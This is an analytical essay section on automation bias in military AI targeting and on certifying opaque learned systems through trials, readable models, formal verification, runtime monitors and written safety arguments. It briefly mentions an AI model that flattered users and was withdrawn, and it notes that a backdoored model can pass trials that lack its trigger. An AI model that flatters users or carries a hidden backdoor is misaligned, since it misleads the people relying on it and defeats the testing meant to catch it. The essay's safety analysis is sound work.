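Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a more obscured picture, so the effect of time alone is unclear. People with the least background in AI switched to the AI's answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake.

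The same test later went to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, counting rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

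Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably an overestimate. The comparison covers 516 cadet rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer is not aversion.

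Civilian participants in another experiment were much easier to sway. Holbrook, Holman and Clingo (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people decide whether images showed enemy combatants or civilians, and then had a robot give its opinion. According to the university's announcement, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), about two thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. Its advice was random. UC Merced also reports that accuracy fell from about 70% for first choices to about 50% for final ones. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike beforehand, and interviews suggested that people took the task seriously.

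The two experiments measured different things, so the two-thirds and 18% figures can't be compared precisely. But the young civilians in the aircraft test had a guide to compare with the picture, while Holbrook's participants had to decide under uncertainty and never learned whether they had been right. People seem to resist bad advice better when they have something to check it against. An officer who reviews an opaque recommendation without time to find new evidence is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

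Soldiers may also be too suspicious of an algorithm. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. It found that they were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This is reassuring about the most dangerous decisions, although soldiers in an experiment know that nobody will blame them for a missed target.

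Two smaller studies of military personnel found no overall change in what people decided. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian cadets and officers play drone operators, with 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. They report no effect of the time limit on the share of attacks. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The share of attacks is also a poor measure of reliance, because it can stay the same if people more often follow both advice to attack and advice to hold back. The participants did feel less responsible with AI and under the shorter limit. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 under the longer limit to 71 under the shorter one.

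McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, studied stress without time pressure. They gave 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 75 of them on active duty, a pattern-guessing task with no deadline, after putting some of them through a standard procedure that raises stress hormones. Stress alone did not change how much the group as a whole relied on its AI partners, but people took longer to overrule an AI than to agree with it. If that holds for targeting, shortening a deadline will prevent people from overruling an AI before it prevents them from agreeing with one.

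### *Vincennes* and Patriot

Two older accidents show how time pressure and trust in a machine can affect the people who must catch its errors. Both systems followed rules written by engineers, so unreadable neural-network weights were not to blame.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board. Later writers disagree about which mistake the crew made. Crootof blames automation bias. In her account, the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with the symbol of an Iranian fighter, and the crew fired despite contrary data, including that a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane. Kahn and colleagues cite the event as an example of aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme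 stress, rejected the identification and substituted their own judgement.

The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. This fits Kahn and colleagues' account better than Crootof's, though misreading a display under stress is not quite the same as distrusting it. On either account, the crew had evidence that could have prevented the attack but did not put it together in time.

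The Patriot cases are clearer. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and was made worse by a practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

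Investigators could trace that misclassification to criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and engineers could narrow those criteria, but the crew could not have done so in a minute. Traceability helps prevent the next accident. It does little to protect the people in the first one unless the operators also have time and a reason to doubt the machine.

### The "20 seconds" at Lavender

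The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published it in April 2024, citing anonymous intelligence officers. According to Airwars' summary, Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets from their apparent links to Hamas. One intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human" apart from stamping approval.

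If reviewers had spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names, the review would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. Nobody could establish a stranger's role in an armed group in 20 seconds unless someone else had already done the work.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

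One anonymous person's account of their own work cannot show how long reviewers took on average. But Kahn and colleagues' explanation doesn't contradict that account, since commanders can accept a low level of confidence and reviewers can also be quick. If the software recorded when each reviewer opened and approved each file, an inspector could settle the question by calculating the average in an afternoon.

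### The military case for speed

Commanders have good reason to want faster decisions. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a strike that takes hours to approve will miss it. The Maven Smart System greatly sped up American targeting in the war against Iran, and Kahn and colleagues write that China and Russia are also experimenting with decision-support software in their command structures. Speed is also official Pentagon policy. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy, which sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and notes that the 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force.

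The experiments give this argument some support. Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants did far better with a fallible AI than with none, and Rice and Keller's did best when they accepted a reliable aid's recommendations. If the deadline is real and the aid is good, a rule that makes people hesitate could lead to deaths.

However, many deadlines come from the attack plan rather than from the risk that a target will move. The school in Minab, for example, was a fixed target on a list that staff had prepared before the war. Software that finds targets in minutes instead of hours could give reviewers more time for each one, provided that commanders don't use all the time saved to attack more targets.

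### The hearing in September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard witnesses on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said that AI had already cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who formally decides often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. Oliverio quotes her as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that shortening the process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement.

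Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to consider whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Systems that rely on statistical inference can give very different outputs after small changes in the input, he said, and people may struggle to reconstruct how a complex one reached a recommendation. He also called for more AI education across the armed forces, with special training for staff who work on targeting.

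Chapa's criteria have a practical advantage over the distinction in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because they apply equally to a missile that chooses its own target and to software that only recommends one. Mysyshyn's objection is harder to answer. An audit might reveal that reviewers had no time to think, but it would do so only after the strikes.

### Would training, warnings or explanations help?

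The cadets' results are the best evidence for training, but they don't prove that it works. West Point selects its students, and the researchers tested the cadets in 2025 but the public in 2022. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reason to trust their own answers. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, so military education plausibly had some effect. But a short course might increase automation bias, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI switched to its answers more often than people with almost none.

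Developers could also show how certain the system is. In the aircraft test, some recommendations came from an AI or analyst described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and others from one still in testing. Cadets switched to the well-tested sources nearly twice as often as to the others (8.5% of the time against 4.6%), while the young civilians hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the label gave no indication of whether to follow it. The cadets acted on a statement about reliability, which helps only if the statement is true. A network that reported high confidence when it was wrong about a school would discourage them from checking an answer that needed it.

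Reading explanations also takes time. A reviewer with 72 seconds who spends 30 on an explanation has 42 left for an independent check. Swaroop's participants received an explanation with every recommendation, in the form of a single symptom that they could check against the rules on the screen. Time pressure still raised their overreliance to 59%. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced the soldiers' aversion and led them to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Less aversion helps only when the recommendation is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

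Under a deadline, a useful explanation would shorten the independent check. An officer can tell what to look up from a note such as "Last reviewed eight years ago" or a link to the newest satellite picture, but not from a heatmap over a roof.

### Would slower procedures or automatic cross-checks help?

When Swaroop's participants were under time pressure and had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, their overreliance was 44% instead of 59%. They took 55 seconds per patient instead of 41, and their average score was about the same. The extra time seemed to help some people more than others. Among participants prone to overreliance, answering first raised accuracy on hard questions from 55% to 70%, although this came from an exploratory analysis. Similarly, a targeting officer could look at the picture and write down what the building is before the software displays its label.

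Armed forces could reserve slower checks for planned targets, such as buildings, and keep a faster procedure for launchers and incoming missiles. They would need to define the categories before a war begins, because commanders under pressure have an incentive to call every target urgent. The forces could also limit how many planned targets each reviewer may approve in an hour, which would be five if each check takes 12 minutes.

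The US military has also added more automation. After the Minab strike, Palantir, Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven changed the software in dozens of ways, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and have stronger procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

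Cross-checks of this kind could help a lot if they direct people's limited time to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, a cross-check that flags 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones would flag 30 wrong and about 48 correct. Twenty people who need 12 minutes for each check could examine all 78 within the hour and would catch 24 of the errors, whereas checking 100 at random would catch 4. About 26 wrong recommendations would still get through, and people might trust 20 of them more because the cross-check had not flagged them.

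The 60% is an assumption, and it depends on whether the cross-check uses different evidence from the original recommendation. If both use the same outdated database entry, the cross-check will repeat the error. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. When new satellite pictures contradict an old entry, it can only raise a flag, and somebody still needs time to investigate.

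## Can a system be certified when its errors cannot be explained?

Some philosophers argue that authorities should treat opaque learned systems the way doctors have treated aspirin and lithium. An authority would measure how well a system performs one specific task and approve it for that task alone, without insisting on an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. Doctors rely on both drugs because trials and experience have shown what they do.

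### The argument from medicine

Doctors have often relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers tested whether large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer in people at high risk. Those who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

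If a good theory predicts results this poorly, a certifier should give more weight to measured results. Suppose an opaque system finds 95% of tumours and a readable one finds 90%. For every 1,000 tumours, a hospital that insists on the readable system would miss 50 more.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that preferring an interpretable system to a more accurate black box may be a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may have this preference, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. In their example, doctors who acted on only four in five of the opaque system's findings would treat 76% of the tumours. This is a good argument about which system a hospital should buy, but it does not help much with certification, because doctors' willingness to use a system does not show that it is safe.

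### How far does the comparison hold?

Results from a drug trial stay relevant because the compound stays the same and human bodies change slowly. A network that nobody retrains also stays the same, but its inputs can change a lot, as when a camera system is used at a new airport or a new kind of camouflage appears. A developer who retrains every four weeks but relies on the original test is like a manufacturer who alters the compound every month and keeps citing the first trial.

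Medicine also has the randomised trial. Researchers assign patients to a drug or a comparison treatment by chance, so even factors nobody has thought of tend to balance out between the groups. A clear difference in outcomes is then evidence that the drug works, even if nobody knows how. Engineers can run an even cleaner comparison by giving two systems the same 10,000 scans, provided someone can establish the right answers. A hospital can check a suspected tumour with a biopsy, but an armed force may never find out whether the man in a car belonged to a militia.

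Trials are also poor at detecting rare harms. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the 3/n rule lets us rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Patients who are already ill may reasonably accept that risk, but no trial of this size could show that flight-control software fails less than once in a billion hours.

An enemy can study a system's trial results and look for gaps in them, which a disease cannot do. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, but an enemy who learns that a system overlooks vehicles under wet straw can cover every vehicle within days. A backdoored model can pass any trial that does not include its trigger.

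Finally, regulators can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful, and operators can withdraw software even faster. OpenAI replaced a model that flattered users in about a day. But withdrawal helps only if somebody notices the failures and the first few are tolerable. US Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped select one of its targets, so it could hardly have noticed a gradual rise in the system's mistakes.

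The medical argument is therefore convincing for a scan reader whose users later learn whether it was right, and for low-risk systems such as Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser. It is much weaker for software that recommends targets, because the enemy adapts, users may never learn whether a recommendation was right, and nobody can undo a strike.

### Would a readable model be less accurate?

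The tumour example assumed that a hospital must choose between accuracy and readability. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models from the start. She thinks trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

A readable model might be a short list of rules, or a score that adds points for age, fast breathing and low blood pressure. If the score is wrong about a patient, a doctor can see which points led to the error. With a black box, the explanation comes from a separate method that may also be wrong, like the heatmaps that highlighted a hospital tag even for networks that ignored it.

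Making a model readable reduces its accuracy on some problems but not on others. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and colleagues built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate. But in the data, patients with asthma died less often than others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered those with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and change it. In 2015 they reported that a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each factor, predicted deaths about as well as the opaque methods they tried.

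So the loss of accuracy largely disappeared for that problem, which had a few dozen inputs that doctors already understood. People still couldn't tell from reading the model why asthma patients did better. They had to know how hospitals treated those patients, and a reader without that knowledge could have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

Readable models are harder to build for images because a single pixel means almost nothing, so nobody can write a useful points score for pixels. Rudin includes computer vision among the areas where readable models could replace black boxes. One such design compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures and displays the matches. An inspector can see that the model matched one roof with another, but not why the two roofs count as similar. A certifier of a camera system may therefore get a partly readable model at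 best.

### Proving what a network will do

Engineers can also certify some properties of a network by mathematical proof, without understanding how the network works. They choose a region of inputs and a property that the outputs must have. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input whose output lacks the property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for the whole region.

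A tiny network might take one input, x, and output 3 − max(0, x − 1). Engineers want to prove that the output never falls below 2 when x is between 0 and 2. If x is at most 1, the max term is zero and the output is 3. If x is between 1 and 2, the output is 4 − x, which is at least 2. These two cases cover all the infinitely many values of x in the range, which testing one value at a time could not do.

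The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Engineers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because they worried that the table was too large for certified aircraft computers, they trained 45 small networks to replace it that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft.

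Testers had tried an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, considered such testing insufficient for the networks because an error could lie between two tested points. Each network has 300 units like the one in the tiny example, so checking every combination of cases could take 2^300 calculations, a number with 91 digits. Their verifier, Reluplex, avoids most of this work. It lets some units temporarily break their rule, adjusts the numbers to repair them, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five failed repairs. After it had split about 10% of the units, the limits it had calculated were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

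The results for some of the ten properties were as follows. Words such as "near" and "distant" stand for exact numerical ranges.

| Input region | Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks; ran out of time on 4 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two versions) | The network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks in each version |
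| Intruder near and approaching from the left | The network advises "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked |
| Large vertical separation | The network never advises a strong turn | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Found an input that breaks the property |

The last result confirmed a discrepancy that engineers had already seen in simulations and planned to correct by retraining. They did not need to know which weights were responsible, since they could run the proofs again on the new network. Running them was slow in 2017, when the proofs for the first property took about 110 hours of computing. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that three verifiers have settled all 186 of the ACAS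 Xu questions, each within a limit of 116 seconds. The verifiers proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. After retraining, an engineer could therefore repeat the whole set in under six hours.

A counterexample doesn't always reveal a danger. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was distant and slow. For 35 networks it sometimes was, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. People still have to choose the right properties to check. Even all ten proofs would not show that following the advice prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

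### How far verifiers reach now

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning verifier settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions. One of the networks had 138 million parameters, and the winner settled all 18 questions about it. These numbers make image networks look much closer to certification than they are. Most of the questions about them take one picture and ask whether small changes to its pixels can alter the answer. With x for the original picture and ε for the largest permitted change to any pixel, the property is

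f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

This property can hold even if the network is wrong about the original picture, and it does not cover the same runway photographed from another angle.

Some small networks are also still hard to verify. One set of 200 questions used vision transformers, a type of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its full range, and the winner proved 123 of the 200. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but there is reason to doubt them because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. This set could hardly expose a false proof, since the winner's developers, who proposed it, say they had filtered out most pictures with known counterexamples.

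Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 90% of the pictures in a standard collection of small photographs. One network trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel classified 84% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and for 66% a verifier could also prove that no permitted change would alter the correct answer. For another network, trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

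Certifiers also have to consider errors in the verifier. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this left no absolute guarantee. An authority would do better to require a written proof that a second, simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition. AI may help to build the tools. Claude Code wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, under human direction in about two months, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

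### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises schools

To prove that a network f recognises schools, engineers would have to prove that f(x) = "school" for every picture x that shows a school. A verifier can handle the condition f(x) = "school", but it also needs "x shows a school" to be written as a condition on pixel values. As with the runway detector, nobody can write that condition, which is why developers train a network instead.

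ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "near and approaching from the left" as ranges of distance and angle. Whether a building is a school also depends on what people do in it, which may not be visible from above. If a barracks becomes a school and its roof stays the same, the same picture needs a different label.

Some researchers describe the pictures using a second network that draws them. In one set of questions from the competition, this drawing network produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether another network estimates the distance correctly. The winner settled 20 of these 21 questions. Such a proof covers every picture the drawing network can produce within the chosen ranges, far more than small changes to one photograph. But nobody has proved that these pictures include everything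 a real camera would see, so the authority would have to establish that by testing.

### A monitor that can take over

Engineers who cannot prove that a network is safe can limit what it is able to do. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor takes over when an unverified component leaves safe limits. On an aircraft it works roughly like this:

1. Engineers set limits on quantities they can measure, such as height, speed and the force on the wings.
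2. The network proposes a command, and the monitor checks whether the aircraft is still far enough inside the limits to recover if the command turns out to be bad.
3. If it is, the command goes through. If not, the monitor disconnects the network and hands control to a simpler controller or a pilot.
4. The backup brings the aircraft back to a safe state.

The margin in step 2 must cover the altitude the aircraft loses while the monitor reacts and the backup levels out. Suppose the aircraft must stay above 1,500 metres and is descending at 100 metres a second. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the aircraft loses 50 metres. If the backup then takes four seconds to level out, at an average descent of 50 metres a second, it loses another 200. The monitor must therefore act at 1,750 metres or higher. A larger margin is safer but interrupts the network more often when nothing is wrong.

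The US Air Force used this approach on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that its Test Pilot School has modified to imitate other aircraft. According to DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, three companies and a university laboratory flew different AI algorithms on it, with a safety pilot on board to take control if needed. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. Engineers first proved the system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when they added machine learning. This was possible because the trips check what the aircraft is doing, regardless of whether a bad command came from a neural network or an ordinary bug.

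The Air Force had previously prohibited machine learning in such flights because of the high risk and lack of independent control, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the USAF Test Pilot School is based. On the X-62A, the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently, but they never had to during the dogfights. The Air Force publicised the work in April 2024 through the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA Announce Breakthrough in Aerospace Machine Learning*. The pilots' record is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic trips intervened, and a limited series of test flights cannot reveal rare failures.

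The method depends on having a measurable limit and a safe alternative. A monitor can stop an aircraft from flying into the ground, but there is no similar limit it can use to stop a system from targeting the wrong building. Holding fire is a safe alternative in a planned strike, but it may not be for a ship under missile attack.

### One in a million or one in ten thousand?

Suppose a network produces one unsafe output per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe output in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one uncaught unsafe output per million hours. As with backup programs, this figure is correct only if the network and the monitor fail independently.

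| How the monitor fails | Share of unsafe outputs it misses | Uncaught unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the network | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 hours |
| Independently, except that 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor | About 1 in 91 | 1 per 91,000 hours |
| Because of a shared cause that makes it miss far more often | 1 in 10 | 1 per 10,000 hours |

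In the second row, a rare shared cause makes the system about 11 times less safe than the simple multiplication suggests. In the third row, the system is 100 times less safe.

Low sun shining into a camera could cause a network and its monitor to fail together. The network misreads the runway, and the monitor, which checks the quality of the same picture, fails to detect the glare. If engineers know that glare caused the network's error, they can test the monitor in glare or give it a different sensor. If they don't know the cause, they cannot tell which conditions to test. They could wait for unsafe outputs to occur naturally, but to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. If one unsafe output occurred every 1,000 hours, that would take about three million hours.

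Testers can check a height limit well with artificial unsafe outputs. They can command thousands of dives in a simulator and check that the monitor stops each one. This works because the monitor responds to the aircraft's height, whatever the reason for the dive. A faulty altimeter that feeds both systems could still make both fail, but engineers can look for shared causes like this on a wiring diagram. Artificial tests are much less convincing for a monitor that judges pictures or runs a second network, because testers would have to invent pictures that cause errors and would naturally choose causes they already know about.

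AI is making the monitor easier to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of proof has historically taken experts years. A monitor is ordinary software with a rule that people can write down, so engineers could use similar methods to prove that it always acts at 1,750 metres. They could also prove that the program running the network does its arithmetic correctly, but this would not make the learned model any safer, because the arithmetic was also correct when the network missed the runway.

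### Putting the argument in writing

An authority still has to decide whether all this evidence is enough. A structured safety argument starts with a claim, such as "the runway detector is safe enough for daylight landings", and breaks it down into smaller claims until each one rests on a particular piece of evidence. AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building such arguments. It has six stages:

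1. Define the component's task, the conditions in which it will operate and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the hazards into requirements for the model, such as a maximum rate of missed runways.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the developers trained it.
5. Verify the model against the requirements with evidence that the developers did not use in training.
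6. Show that the model still meets the requirements inside the complete system, and that the system can tolerate its remaining errors.

AMLAS does not require developers to explain every error, but it helps them judge what an unexplained error means for the approval. Suppose the requirement is at most one missed runway in 50,000 landings, and the detector misses a runway for reasons investigators cannot explain. If the miss happened in fog, outside the approved conditions, the model's test results may still be valid, but the developers have to explain why the detector was used in fog. If it happened in clear daylight, a single miss is compatible with the requirement. Four misses in 50,000 landings would suggest that the detector does not meet the requirement, because a detector that just met it would miss four or more runways only about 2% of the time. The authority could agree in advance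 to suspend the approval after a fourth miss, whether or not anybody has found a cause.

Any review of the detector's misses should consider where and when they occurred, as well as how many there were. Two misses at the same airport at the same time of day might be within the limit and still suggest that the detector fails there regularly. The developers would then have to re-examine their claim that the data were complete, and the airport might have to stop using the detector in the meantime.

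A written argument can also give false reassurance, since the people who write it usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An authority should therefore have independent reviewers look for evidence against each claim, ideally starting with any unexplained failures.

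### Comparing the methods

Developers can combine these methods. For the runway detector, they could use trials to estimate how often it misses a runway, proofs to cover small changes to chosen pictures, and a monitor to keep the aircraft above a safe height. They would have to consider tampering separately for each method. Trials give no guarantee against a hidden backdoor. A proof covers the weights in the file, whoever chose them, so even an otherwise undetectable backdoor cannot break the proved property inside the proved region.

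| Method | Claim it supports | Does it need a known cause? | Does it survive tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing and repairing faults | This fault will not cause the same failure again | Yes | Only if investigators find the tampering |
| Counting failures in trials | Failures are rarer than a stated limit in similar conditions | No | No, if the trigger is absent from the trials |
| Readable model | People can check the rule behind each output | No, and it often reveals the cause | Partly: reviewers may notice a strange rule, but poisoned data can produce a plausible one |
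| Formal proof | No input in a stated region breaks a stated property | No | Yes, inside that region, if the verifier is sound and the installed file is the one it checked |
| Runtime monitor | The system stays within measurable limits | Not to enforce the limits, but often to show that the monitor and the network fail independently | Yes, if the attacker cannot reach the monitor, its sensors or the backup |
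| Structured safety argument | The evidence taken together justifies a stated use | No, but it must set out how to handle unexplained failures | Only if it covers tampering and has separate evidence against it |
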